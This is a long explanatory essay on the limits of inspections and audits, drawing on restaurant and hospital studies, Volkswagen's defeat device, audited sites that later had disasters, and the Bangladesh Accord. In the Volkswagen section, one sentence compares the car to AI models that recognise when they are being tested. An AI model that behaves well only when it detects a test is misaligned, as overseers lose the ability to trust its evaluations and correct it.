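Restaurant inspections are closer to factory audits, because a person walks around looking for faults. In Las Vegas, a health inspector often checks several restaurants in the same casino or shopping centre on one visit. The first restaurant has no warning, but the others may hear that the inspector is coming. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) uses 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants to compare each restaurant's results when it was inspected first on a visit with its results when it was inspected later on a visit.

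Restaurants received 21% more penalty points when the inspector visited them first, and 31% more critical violations, those most directly linked to food poisoning. The difference was concentrated in faults that staff could fix quickly. Makofske found no clear difference in the most serious hazards, many of which staff could not fix in a few hours, but these were also rare. *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske 2018), an earlier study of Los Angeles County, found a smaller effect, with surprise inspections detecting 7.75% more violations. The Los Angeles records did not show which restaurant the inspector visited first, so Makofske counted some surprise visits as expected, which probably shrank the estimate.

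In Las Vegas, the warning was at most a few hours. A factory with two weeks' notice could do far more to stage compliance, but it would also have time to make real repairs, so the effect of longer notice may not be proportionally larger.

Businesses can also learn what to expect from a particular inspector. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) found that inspectors new to a Florida restaurant reported 27% more violations on average than returning ones. This was partly because restaurants had adapted to what their usual inspector cared about, and partly because inspectors paid more attention on a first visit. An unannounced audit is therefore still partly predictable if the same auditor returns.

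### Hospitals and drug factories

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, inspects them without announcing the date, usually over several days. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, who were admitted during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before or after.

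About 7.0% of patients admitted in inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.2% in other weeks. Adjusted for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. At major teaching hospitals it was 0.38 points, or about one fewer per 260. The true overall gap could be close to zero, and the researchers found no clear change in several measures of patient safety that might have explained it. But if the gap is real, hospitals could give better care than they usually did, and returned to their usual care after the inspectors left.

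The unannounced date did not prevent this, because once the inspector reaches the front desk, the rest of the hospital has advance warning, just as the second restaurant inspected in a Las Vegas casino does.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long given foreign drug factories notice of inspections, while it generally arrives unannounced at American ones. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office reported that foreign factories were getting up to 12 weeks' notice. In 2014 the FDA began piloting short-notice and unannounced inspections in India. The journalist Katherine Eban, whose book *Bottle of Lies* (2019) covers the pilot, reported that the share of inspections with the worst result rose by almost 60% during the pilot, which the agency ended in 2015.

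The FDA pilot is weaker evidence than the restaurant study because the agency did not choose plants at random, and a tougher office in India might have found more problems even on announced visits. In May 2025 the agency said it would expand unannounced inspections abroad. Advance notice evidently doesn't let a drug factory hide everything, since the agency also said it already found serious deficiencies at foreign plants more than twice as often as at American ones, even though the foreign plants were warned.

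### Where surprise made no difference

The best test of whether advance notice changes inspection results found no effect. Ehlers and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*, randomly assigned 12 Danish public hospitals to unannounced inspections and 11 to announced ones. They also assigned the nine inspectors to teams at random, so that strict inspectors would not all end up in one group. The teams checked 113 indicators covering how the hospital was organised, how patients moved through treatment, and safety.

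Inspectors found faults 0.6 percentage points less often on the surprise visits, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data were consistent with anything from 2.5 points less often to 1.3 points more often. Surprise visits made no detectable difference on the most safety-critical standards either.

Short and colleagues' records of factory social audits provide weaker evidence of an effect in the same direction. Auditors recorded about 0.2 more violations in unannounced audits than in announced ones, compared with an average of 6.5 per audit. The p-value was 0.15, meaning a gap at least this large would occur about 15% of the time if notice had no effect. The true difference is therefore unlikely to be much more than half a violation, well below the effect in Las Vegas.

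Some inspectors see advantages in giving notice. *Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program* concludes that announced inspections appear to help managers keep control of food safety. A manager who knows the date can be there, have the records ready and ask questions. This fits Palmarozzo's account that factories improved more after announced audits, though some of that improvement may have been staged.

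### When surprise helps

These results are compatible if surprise inspections work only for faults that the factory or hospital can hide quickly and that an inspector could see if they weren't hidden.

| Fault | Can a warning hide it? | Can a surprise visitor see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked exit, or workers without masks | Yes, within minutes | Yes |
| Under-age workers on the factory floor | Yes, within minutes | Only by getting inside before they leave |
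| Long hours hidden by a second set of pay records | The false records are ready all year | Rarely by day, more easily at night |
| Fees that workers paid to recruiters abroad | Recruiters hid them before the job began | No |
| A treatment plant too small for the factory | No | Yes, but so can an expected visitor |

An unannounced inspection should make a large difference for the blocked exit and almost none for the recruitment fees or the treatment plant. The Las Vegas results fit this well, since the effect was greatest for faults that staff could fix quickly and an inspector could see in a kitchen.

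The Danish hospitals fit it fairly well. A ward can tidy its corridors in a few weeks, but it can't easily retrain its staff or rewrite months of patient records. The hospitals had also agreed to take part in the trial, so even the surprise group knew that inspectors might come. And if staff in both groups became more careful once inspectors arrived, as staff in American hospitals seem to have done, both groups would have looked equally good. The trial shows that notice barely changed what the inspectors found, but it can't show that they saw the hospitals operating as usual.

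The factory audits are harder to explain. Short and colleagues' checklist included many faults that a factory can fix in a morning. Perhaps word of many surprise audits had leaked, as workers in Bangladesh described, or guards kept the auditors waiting at the gate. Or perhaps factories rarely fix such faults even when they have notice. The records do not show which explanation is correct.

Unannounced audits can do little about some abuses, such as charging workers recruitment fees. One company with two factories in Malaysia had asked for videotaped interviews with new workers to confirm that they had not paid anyone for their jobs. Nearly all the Bangladeshi workers Transparentem interviewed there said recruiters had forced them to lie on camera before they could fly. One had already paid a recruiter 140,000 taka, about $1,650. The company's own safeguard had led recruiters to create false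 evidence before the workers had seen the factory.

In such cases, time and privacy are likely to help more than surprise. After one of Transparentem's investigations, two sets of buyers audited the same factory. One team interviewed 135 workers in four hours and found no major problem that needed immediate correction. The other interviewed 210 workers over two and a half days and found several. Four hours gave the first team little chance to win the trust of 135 people, though the teams may also have differed in skill.

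The auditing firm ELEVATE has compared its own audits with its surveys of workers. Human Rights Watch reports that 30% of the workers surveyed in Bangladesh had experienced or witnessed sexual harassment, while the firm's audits there recorded inhumane treatment, a category that includes harassment, in 0.18% of cases. The ratio between these figures means little because one counts workers and the other counts audit findings, but if nearly a third of workers have seen harassment, it must be present in far more than one factory in 500. Unannounced audits would not have closed that gap, because workers have the same reason to keep quiet whenever a supervisor is nearby. Only 10% of 250 large fashion brands said in 2020 that their audits included interviews away from the factory.

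Surprise audits also don't help if findings are left out of the report. An auditor in Myanmar told Human Rights Watch that a report submitted with over 20 findings came back with nine because the brand wanted the factory to pass. Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers* (2025) accuses the auditing firm Intertek of writing up one audit of a Thai clothing factory in three different ways. Workers' claims over that factory have gone to court in Britain.

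### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen's cars could detect an inspection automatically, so the company did not need the two weeks' notice a factory manager might get. Zou compares this case to the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days, because in both cases readings were lower than normal on test days.

Regulators tested a new car model's exhaust in a laboratory, where its driven wheels turned on rollers and a driver followed a fixed schedule of speeds. The schedule was public so that every manufacturer faced the same test. Volkswagen's engine software monitored steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these matched the test, the software ran the emission controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the car gave off far more nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. Lawyers call such software a defeat device. AI models that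 recognise when someone is testing them now raise a similar worry.

An unannounced laboratory test would have made no difference, because the car would have detected that test too. Gujarat's reforms, such as assigning the tester at random and paying it more, would not have helped either. The laboratory was already measuring the car's behaviour correctly, but the car behaved that way only during the test.

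The cheating came to light because researchers measured how much diesel cars polluted in everyday driving. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to do the testing. Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them through cities, over hills and along motorways. One, a Volkswagen Passat, went from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

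The Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, and a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so ordinary driving alone could not explain the excess. Broken emission controls were also an unlikely explanation, because both Volkswagens had passed when the team tested them in a laboratory belonging to California's air regulator. But three cars were too few to prove that a manufacturer was cheating, and the instruments could not show what the software was doing.

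Volkswagen blamed technical faults, and in December 2014 it recalled about half a million cars in the United States for a software update. California's regulator then tested updated cars and found that they still polluted too much on the road. The regulator and the EPA refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained why. In September 2015, more than a year after the road tests were published, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed the device.

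## Disasters at sites that had passed an audit

Some sites have passed an audit and then had a fatal disaster, in one case within days. These cases are not typical of audits, but they led to lawsuits and criminal investigations, which uncovered emails and calculations that outsiders rarely see.

An audit can fail to prevent a disaster in four ways. The hazard may be outside the audit's scope, meaning what the auditor agreed to check. The auditor may miss it. The auditor may see it but understate it, for instance by choosing a more lenient method of calculation. Or the auditor may report it and nobody acts. Each failure needs a different remedy. Widening the scope, for example, does not stop an auditor from understating a hazard already within it.

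| Case | What the auditor approved | Time before the harm | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rana Plaza, 2013 | Labour conditions at one tenant | Months | Outside the scope |
| Multifabs, 2017 | Labour and safety conditions | 14 months | Boiler probably outside the scope, other faults missed |
| Ali Enterprises, 2012 | Labour and safety conditions | Weeks | Missed |
| PIP implants, to 2010 | The maker's design file and quality system | Yearly audits throughout | Missed |
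| Brumadinho, 2019 | The stability of the dam | 4 months | Seen and softened |
| Jensen Farms, 2011 | Food safety at a packing shed | 6 days | Reported and ignored |

### Hazards outside the scope

TÜV India, a subsidiary of the German firm TÜV Rheinland, had carried out a social audit of Phantom Apparel, one of the five clothing factories in Rana Plaza. (TÜV Rheinland is independent of TÜV SÜD, the German company that certified the Brumadinho dam.) Human Rights Watch reports that after the collapse, TÜV said it had followed the procedures of the Business Social Compliance Initiative, a business association's scheme, and that these did not cover fire and building safety.

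This defence is fair as far as the building goes, since a social auditor is rarely qualified to say whether a column will hold. The brands had accepted a code that left the building out, so they share the blame for what it missed. But a pass is dangerous if people take it to mean more than the auditor checked. *Fig Leaf for Fashion*, a report by the campaigners Kelly, Miedema and colleagues (2019), lists Rana Plaza among the factories that auditors had declared safe. A plain statement on the first page of the audit report that nobody had examined the structure would have made the pass harder to misread.

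The defence also does not address everything the audit allegedly missed. In 2016 survivors and human rights groups complained to Germany's National Contact Point, a government office that hears complaints about multinational companies but cannot award damages. They alleged that the audit had missed child labour and violations of workers' right to organise, which social audits are supposed to cover. The office's June 2018 report raised concerns about auditors' technical expertise, their methods and how they are paid.

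Even a structural audit might not have been enough. Large cracks appeared in the building the day before it collapsed, and an engineer who saw them warned that it was unsafe, but the factories called their workers in the next morning. Inspectors also need the backing of someone with the power to keep people out of an unsafe building.

At the Multifabs factory, also in Bangladesh, a boiler exploded on 3 July 2017, killing 13 people and injuring more than 50. The factory belonged to the Bangladesh Accord, a binding safety programme between brands and unions, but the Accord did not cover boilers. According to *Failing workers by design* (Miedema, 2019), the brands relied on social audits for boiler safety. TÜV Rheinland had audited the factory in May 2016 and given it a B, which required no follow-up.

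Checking a pressure vessel is a specialist's job, and Miedema's account doesn't indicate that the auditor had agreed to do it. If it hadn't, the brands were relying on a check that nobody was making, and the defence that the check was outside the audit's scope is as good here as at Rana Plaza.

The rest of the audit is harder to defend. The Accord's engineers had inspected the same factory, so their findings can be used to check TÜV's. They found 131 safety violations in April 2014, and over 40 of these were still uncorrected in August 2016, three months after TÜV's visit. TÜV's auditor had listed nine safety issues. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, since engineers know more about sprinklers than a social auditor does, and some of the 40 may have been outside the auditor's code. Miedema also works for the Clean Clothes Campaign, which wants to replace this kind of auditing. But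 the Accord had published its findings, which an auditor could have looked up without engineering training, and the TÜV report never mentioned them.

### Hazards the auditor missed

In September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers. Bars on exits and windows had trapped them. RINA had given the factory an SA8000 certificate only weeks earlier. SAI had cleared the firm the year before, after Sharfudeen complained about it.

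RINA could not have argued that fire safety was outside the audit's scope, because SA8000 covers it as part of health and safety. Barred windows are also easy to notice. Kelly and colleagues say the auditors had reportedly never visited the building. If that is right, the audit failed because no auditor inspected the site, and neither surprise visits nor better training would have helped.

In 2020 a Karachi court convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately. No auditor could have predicted arson, so the verdict counts in RINA's favour on the cause of the fire. It doesn't change how RINA should be judged on the exits, which have to open however a fire starts.

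The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) deceived auditors who visited it every year. In Europe, a manufacturer needs approval from a private certifier, called a notified body, before it can put the CE safety mark on breast implants. PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland. PIP sold about a million substandard implants between 2001 and 2010, according to Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024). It filled many of them with its own cheap gel instead of the approved one, and hid this gel during the auditors' visits.

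In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland argues that its legal role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test the finished implants. The company adds that PIP gave its auditors extensive false documents and that the French criminal courts recognised it as a victim of the fraud. The European Union's top court took a similar view of the law in 2017, ruling that notified bodies have no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or go through a manufacturer's business records.

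The Cour d'appel (2021) in Aix-en-Provence thought that a much simpler check would have exposed PIP. Only one supplier was authorised to sell PIP the approved gel, so comparing PIP's purchases with the number of implants it made would have revealed an obvious mismatch over several years. That mismatch would have justified surprise visits, which would have found the hidden gel.

A million implants in nine years is about 110,000 a year. If each held 300 grams of gel, an illustrative figure, PIP needed 33 tonnes a year. If it bought much less than that, it would have been filling implants with something else.

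TÜV Rheinland says its job was to check the manufacturing procedure. That defence works against the charge that it should have cut implants open, but it is weaker against the charge that it should have compared the manufacturer's purchases with its output, because that comparison is a check on the procedure. The EU court did not require auditors to look at such records routinely, so the fault lies partly in the rules. Rules that the EU adopted in 2017 now require a surprise audit at least once every five years.

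### Brumadinho and the dam that would not pass

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding wet mining waste, called tailings, collapsed at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, owned by the mining company Vale. The collapse killed 270 people and two unborn babies. Many of the dead were mine workers having lunch in a canteen below the dam. Four months earlier, a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD had certified the dam as stable.

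Here the certificate covered the exact hazard that killed people, and the auditors had found it. BBC's *Brazil dam* describes emails and documents, seized by investigators, showing that TÜV SÜD employees had known for about a year that the dam was prone to liquefaction, in which solid waste starts to move like a liquid. In May 2018 one of them wrote that "everything points that it won't pass". TÜV SÜD calculated that the dam fell short of the official safety level. According to the investigators, the firm got round this by changing how it certified the dam and attaching conditions that a working mine would struggle to meet, such as no explosions nearby.

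World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019) reports a factor of safety of 1.09 for the dangerous case, in which the waste cannot drain. This factor is the strength holding a dam in place divided by the load pushing it out, so the dam appeared to be only 9% stronger than it needed to be. But the calculation depended on readings of water pressure inside the dam, which the summary describes as unreliable. If the engineers had overestimated the dam's strength by 10%, the true factor would have been 0.99, and a dam with a factor below 1 should fail.

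TÜV SÜD had a financial incentive to certify the dam. It had contracts worth €4 million with Vale at and around the site, and two other companies had refused to certify the dam and lost the work. One was Tractebel, according to prosecutors quoted in Engineering News' *Vale fired inspection firm that failed to certify dam*. A prosecutor told Agência Brasil (2020) that Vale controlled its auditors through "retaliation and reward". Vale said regular audits had found nothing to suggest that the dam was about to fail.

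In the earlier inequality, p was therefore close to 1, and V was at most €4 million, since some of the money would have been spent on the work itself. TÜV SÜD later estimated its likely costs from the disaster at about €100 million. With those figures, signing pays unless the chance of a collapse that is traced to the auditor is above 4%. The dam had already stood for decades, and an engineer might well have thought the risk in any one year was lower than that. The staff who signed would also not have paid the €100 million themselves.

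The two refusals show that auditors can turn down a big client, but also that this achieves little if the client can ask another firm. Suppose each auditing firm has only a 30% chance of signing off a dam that should fail the audit. A client that can try three firms has about a 66% chance of getting its certificate. Requiring auditors to report every refusal to the regulator would weaken this tactic, even if auditors became no more honest.

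TÜV SÜD has argued that its declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time. In a 2019 statement, it also said that the declaration described the dam's condition when the firm sent the document to Vale, and that a very comprehensive report came with it. The second argument has some force, because a reader of the full report could have seen how weak the dam was, so Vale can hardly claim that the auditor hid this from it. But the declaration gave only a yes-or-no answer on stability, and the people in the canteen did not have the report behind it. In March 2019 TÜV SÜD wrote to Vale that it could not confirm the stability of nine dams, because its calculations had used "optimistic choices of parameters".

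Refusing to certify the dam would not have strengthened it, but the victims' lawyers argue that a refusal would have led to evacuations, limits on the mine's work and public warnings. Moving the canteen alone could have saved many lives.

### A warning on the first page

Food auditors usually give a score, which can obscure what they found. On 25 July 2011 an auditor gave Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, 96 out of 100 and a rating of "superior". People began falling ill with listeria from its cantaloupes on 31 July. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention eventually counted 147 illnesses and 33 deaths.

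The farm had hired the auditing firm Primus Labs, which sent a subcontractor. On the first page of the report, the auditor noted that the farm put no disinfectant in the water it used to wash the melons. FDA guidance, which is not legally binding, recommended disinfectant. The auditing firms told investigators from a US House committee that they did not hold growers to that guidance.

That is a kind of scope defence, but a weak one. The auditor had recorded the lack of disinfectant, so the failure came afterwards, in a scoring system that still let the farm earn a superior rating and in buyers who went by the rating. In 2013 the two brothers who owned the farm pleaded guilty to selling contaminated food and later received probation.

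### Who has paid

An auditor's liability matters here mainly because it makes up much of F, the penalty for slanting a report. Liability has been slow and unpredictable.

Courts have disagreed over whether TÜV Rheinland was liable in the PIP breast implant case. A French court held the firm liable in 2013. An appeal court cleared it two years later, so hundreds of women had to repay their damages, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a pensioner's €40,000 claim in 2017. In 2021, a court in Aix-en-Provence found the firm liable. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay each plaintiff €3,000 and that more than 13,000 women were involved, which would come to about €39 million. Three months later, the Paris appeal court also found the firm liable,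 but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010.

France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, ruled on several of these cases in May 2023, and accounts of the result differ. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses : la responsabilité du certificateur allemand confirmée* reported that the court had definitively confirmed TÜV's liability. TÜV Rheinland stressed that the court had quashed the earlier judgments in whole or in part and sent the matter to a different appeal court, in Lyon. Both accounts can be true, because the court objected partly to the dates used to assign liability. In one judgment, the Cour de cassation (2023) objected that the appeal court had blamed the firm for implants sold from April 2001, while also finding that the fraud began in late 2002 and that the firm should have noticed it at an audit in November 2004. In January 2024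 a court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay over €10 million to 605 of 1,319 plaintiffs, or about €16,500 each. Its lawyer recommended an appeal.

In Brazil, the criminal trial of 16 people over the Brumadinho dam collapse opened on 23 February 2026, with charges that include 272 counts of homicide. Eleven of the defendants are from Vale and five from TÜV SÜD, according to ECCHR, a legal non-profit in Berlin that supports the victims' families. In Germany, prosecutors have been investigating a TÜV SÜD manager since 2019 on suspicion of negligent homicide. They had not brought charges as of 1 December 2026, a delay that ECCHR criticises in *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, and the time limit for charges expires in January 2029. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse* reports that prosecutors expect to finish the investigation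 by early 2027.

About 1,500 people and communities are also suing TÜV SÜD in Munich for roughly €600 million. After hearings in May 2026, the court decided to call witnesses and a technical expert, according to *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026), a statement by the claimants' law firm, Pogust Goodhead. The court is applying Brazilian law under German procedure, so TÜV SÜD's argument that it complied with Brazilian law could matter a great deal.

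The first witness, a Brazilian engineer facing criminal charges, testified on 2 December. Knauth (2026), in *Unfall*, reports that the engineer said staff in Brazil saw a German colleague as something like their superior. This matters for whether the German parent company is responsible or only its subsidiary. The claimants' lawyer said that Brazilian staff had shown the German engineer a presentation about their doubts, and that the decision to certify the dam followed immediately.

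The US Securities and Exchange Commission got money from the mine's owner, Vale, much sooner. In 2023 Vale agreed to pay $55.9 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the safety of its dams, without admitting or denying the claims (SEC's *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges* (2023)). Victims of an earlier Brazilian dam disaster, at Mariana in 2015, have also had more success against an owner. They won a ruling in England against the mining company BHP in November 2025, and the Court of Appeal refused BHP permission to appeal in May 2026.

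An auditor deciding whether to sign would have to discount such penalties heavily, because they may come ten years later or never, and the person who signed may have retired by then. Damage to reputation has not obviously made up for this weak deterrent. Insurance Journal's *German Firm Quits Safety Inspection Business Following Brazilian Dam Collapse* (2019) quotes TÜV SÜD's chief executive, Axel Stepken, as saying that the disaster had not hurt the firm's orders and that revenue from its other business was steady. Kelly and colleagues found that the auditors in the factory disasters faced few if any consequences and that their revenues had kept growing.

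Heavier liability could backfire, though. TÜV SÜD stopped inspecting such dams, and if all the firms with the most to lose leave, mines will have to hire firms that can't pay much in damages. Auditors who stay may also protect themselves by excluding anything dangerous from the scope of their audits. Liability would work better if the law also specified what auditors have to check.

### What disasters cannot show

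These cases don't show how often audits fail. Kelly and colleagues drew on more than 200 documented failures of social audits, which the Clean Clothes Campaign had collected over thirty years. They also say that the industry issues tens of thousands of audit reports and certificates a year. At 20,000 a year, the total over twenty years would be 400,000, or about one documented failure for every 2,000 reports and certificates.

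That figure is almost useless for estimating how often auditors get things wrong. Campaigners only hear about some of the failures, and a locked exit kills nobody until there is a fire. In Gujarat, backchecks at ordinary plants showed that auditors had falsely passed 29% of readings. Those audits were of a different kind, but the contrast shows how much an estimate of auditor error depends on whether someone checks the sites that had no disaster.

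A list of disasters also can't settle whether audits save lives. If 8,000 audited factories had eight deadly fires and 2,000 unaudited ones had four, two-thirds of the fires would have happened at audited factories, even though those factories had half the risk. That difference could still be a selection effect, with safer factories being more likely to be audited. Deadly fires are also so rare that a few more or fewer, by chance, would change the answer.

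The single case of Brumadinho proves that a well-known certifier can approve a structure that its own staff expected to fail the test. It also suggests that counting disasters would understate the problem. TÜV SÜD withdrew its assurance for nine dams in March 2019, but any of them still standing would be counted as successful audits.

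## Programmes that inspected and also enforced repairs

Within weeks of the Rana Plaza collapse, clothing brands and trade unions signed a contract that sent engineers to inspect Bangladesh's garment factories and required the brands to stop buying from any owner who refused to make repairs. The results are probably the strongest evidence that outside inspection can make workplaces physically safer, but they show less clearly which part of the contract mattered.

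### How the Bangladesh Accord worked

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) ran for five years, and factories under it did not choose or pay their inspector. A committee of three union and three company representatives, chaired by the International Labour Organization, appointed a chief safety inspector who could not work for any brand, union or factory. The committee could not interfere with the inspector's visits or reports unless there was clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. The brands shared the cost according to how much clothing they bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each.

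The inspector had two weeks to send a report to the factory, its workers' representatives and the brands, and at most six weeks to publish it with the repair plan. The brands then had to make the factory carry out the repairs by fixed deadlines. A factory that refused got a notice, then a warning, and finally lost its orders from every brand in the Accord. An owner can ignore a social audit from one small customer much more easily than pressure from all the main customers at once.

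Under the Accord, workers could refuse to enter a building they had good reason to think unsafe, and could complain to the inspector in confidence. *Binding Power* (Anner 2018) counts 571 complaints by March 2018, 414 of them about health and safety. The Accord made one factory rehire a worker it had fired for serving on its safety committee.

The brands also had to agree prices that let factories afford the repairs, and broadly keep up their orders with the main suppliers for two years. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to arbitration and enforce the award in the courts of its home country. The unions brought cases against two brands in 2016, and both brands settled. The second agreed to pay $2.3 million over delays at its 150 suppliers.

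### What the factories repaired

By March 2018, the engineers had found 131,953 hazards in 1,621 factories and confirmed that the factories had fixed 97,235 of them (74%). When the Accord began, 97% of the factories had gates that could trap workers in a fire, and nearly all of those factories had since fixed the problem. The engineers also found 50 buildings so weak that everyone had to leave until the owners made them safe. The Accord had barred 96 factories from selling to any of its brands for not making their repairs.

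But the repairs were slow. Anner reports that 1,247 factories were behind schedule and 823 still had no adequate fire alarm system. The RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council took over the inspections in 2020. Its latest figures, in the *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026), cover 156,325 hazards in 1,773 factories, 81% of which its engineers had confirmed as fixed by 30 June. Inspectors found about 60,000 of those hazards on follow-up visits, so a single inspection, however good, would have missed many of them.

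The RMG Sustainability Council's edition for 31 March 2026 shows how much the average hides:

| Type of hazard | Engineers confirmed the repair | Confirmed, or ready for checking |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical faults | 92% | 95% |
| Escape routes | 74% | 89% |
| Weak structures needing reinforcement | 73% | 79% |
| Fire alarms | 54% | 64% |
| Sprinklers and other fire suppression | 52% | 61% |
| Boilers | 7% | 72% |

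As with social audits, repairs to expensive equipment lag behind. The boiler figure is low partly because routine checks of boiler repairs began only in June 2025, long after the explosion at Multifabs showed that the Accord did not cover boilers. The second column also shows why the engineers go back, since a programme that accepted the factories' word would have reported 72% of boiler repairs as complete.

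Removing hazards should prevent deaths, but that effect is harder to show. Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved* gives a campaigner's count of 414 deaths in factory fires from 2006 to 2009, compared with about 40 deaths in safety accidents in the five years after Rana Plaza. The fall is large, but a single disaster can dominate such counts, and they do not separate Accord factories from others.

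### Covered and uncovered factories

*Multi–stakeholder initiatives in Bangladesh after Rana Plaza* (Kabeer, Haq and Sulaiman, 2019) reports a survey of 1,500 workers from 240 factories, conducted in the workers' homes, where managers could not listen in. Most worked in factories that belonged to the Accord, to the Alliance (a similar programme run by mainly American brands), or to both. They were more likely than workers elsewhere to say that building safety and safety training had improved since the collapse, and this difference remained after adjusting for factory size. They also earned more from overtime and bonuses, though basic pay was about the same.

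Kabeer and colleagues warn that the brands may already have been buying from better factories, so part of the difference could be a selection effect. Feeling safe is also a crude measure, since 88% of workers in small factories outside both programmes felt safe too.

*Impact of Accord & Alliance Led Compliance Measures on RMG Firm Performances* (Hossain, Iqbal and Chowdhury, 2023) deals with some of this by comparing changes between 2013 and 2018 in 179 firms in a safety programme and 143 outside one. The share of workers who thought their building was risky fell by about 9 percentage points more in the programme firms. There was no clear difference for fire or electrical risks. But the survey took place in 2019, so the answers about 2013 presumably relied on memory. Also, a third of the programme firms belonged only to the government's own programme, which had weaker follow-up.

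Neither study had engineers inspect the factories that were not covered, so nobody knows how many of the 97,235 repairs would have happened anyway after a disaster that frightened the whole industry. Most of them probably would not have, since the same owners had left those hazards in place through years of social audits.

### What it cost, and who paid

The Accord employed 94 specialist engineers and spent about $11 million a year, which was roughly $6,800 per factory, or less than $5 for each of the 2.5 million workers it covered. These figures exclude the cost of repairs, and factory owners paid for most of those.

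Owners complained most about the cost of repairs. Kabeer and colleagues cite interviews with 109 managers, none of whom had received help from brands with that cost. One employer said buyers asked for "gold" and paid in "silver". Anner found that the price of Bangladeshi trousers sold to the United States fell by 13% after Rana Plaza. Managers also said that inspectors contradicted one another, made mistakes and allowed too little time. Hossain and colleagues found that safer workplaces brought a tiny gain in productivity and no detectable gain in profits or access to customers, which helps explain why owners had not made the repairs until they were forced to.

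Some critics think the programmes also harmed workers financially. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* estimates that Bangladesh had 28.3% fewer garment jobs in 2017 than it would have had without the disaster and the response to it. Bossavie, Cho and Heath compared garment workers with workers in other industries. A summary of their study, *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, reports that conditions improved but women's wages fell 20% by 2016, after a short-lived rise.

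These would be heavy losses, but the Accord could have caused only a small share of them. Both studies measure everything that happened to the industry after April 2013, including the damage to its reputation and a 77% rise in the minimum wage. *Does social compliance lead to export upgrading* (Ahsan and Iqbal, 2025) reports preliminary results that safety compliance slowed factories' move into higher-quality products, though it encouraged them to adopt cost-saving technology.

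### Which part did the work

Anner credits the Accord's success to the unions' role, its legal force, its openness and its requirement that brands share costs. The role of cost-sharing is doubtful, given what the 109 managers said. The arbitration cases eventually brought some money, but the unions did not file them until the programme's fourth year.

The Alliance offers a rough test of the others. Companies controlled it, unions had little say, and no union could take a member to arbitration. Yet just-style's *Bangladesh Alliance releases final factory safety report* says that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs, and 90% of those most critical to life. Devex put the Accord's figure at 84% at about that time. So a binding contract with unions may not be necessary to get factories repaired. But the Alliance reported its own results, and it shared about half its factories with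 the Accord, whose engineers may have secured many of the repairs. The Alliance might also have demanded less of factories without a stricter rival.

The Alliance, like the Accord, published its findings and cut off factories that did not make repairs. The government's programme had much less leverage over its factories, because most of them did not supply the big brands. It inspected 1,549 factories but later reported working with only 754 of them. Its factories were often smaller and poorer than those in the other two programmes, so a lack of money could explain some of the difference in results.

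When Kabeer and colleagues surveyed workers about why their factory had changed, 88% named pressure from buyers and 0.4% named trade unions. The workers probably saw little of the unions' work, which took place in a committee abroad. Still, their answer fits the evidence from Gap, where failing an audit changed nothing until it put orders at risk. The threat of losing orders is the most likely reason that owners acted, and the engineers made sure they fixed the right problems. *Regulating Factory Safety in the Bangladeshi Garment Industry*, as summarised by the Worker-Driven Social Responsibility Network, also stresses enforcement, along with proper resources and openness. But no study of the Accord can separate the effects of its parts, because the programme introduced them all at once, as the Gujarat experiment did, and lacked that experiment's control group.

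### Did it take a catastrophe?

Unions and campaigners proposed a binding agreement before Rana Plaza collapsed. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, Gap contributed to the text but announced in October 2012 that it would rely on its own monitoring instead. After the collapse, over 200 brands signed. This suggests that an industry accepts such terms only when the alternative is a public scandal.

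A catastrophe alone was evidently not enough to produce an agreement. Pakistan had no equivalent until 2023, more than ten years after the Ali Enterprises fire. Bangladesh's disaster was far bigger, and a draft agreement was ready when it happened.

Keeping the programme running has also been difficult. A Bangladeshi court ordered the second Accord to stop work by the end of November 2018, just-style reported at the time. *The Political Economy of Private and Public Regulation in Post-Rana Plaza Bangladesh* (Bair, Anner and Blasi, 2020) argues that the government and the industry resisted the Accord because they feared losing control over a cheap workforce. The inspections passed to the RMG Sustainability Council, where factory owners share control with brands and unions, so the inspected parties have a say in their own inspection. *Bangladeshi Factory Safety Monitor Admits Work is 'Not Without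 Its Challenges'* (Chua, 2025) reports that labour groups warned in April 2025 that safety was slipping back.

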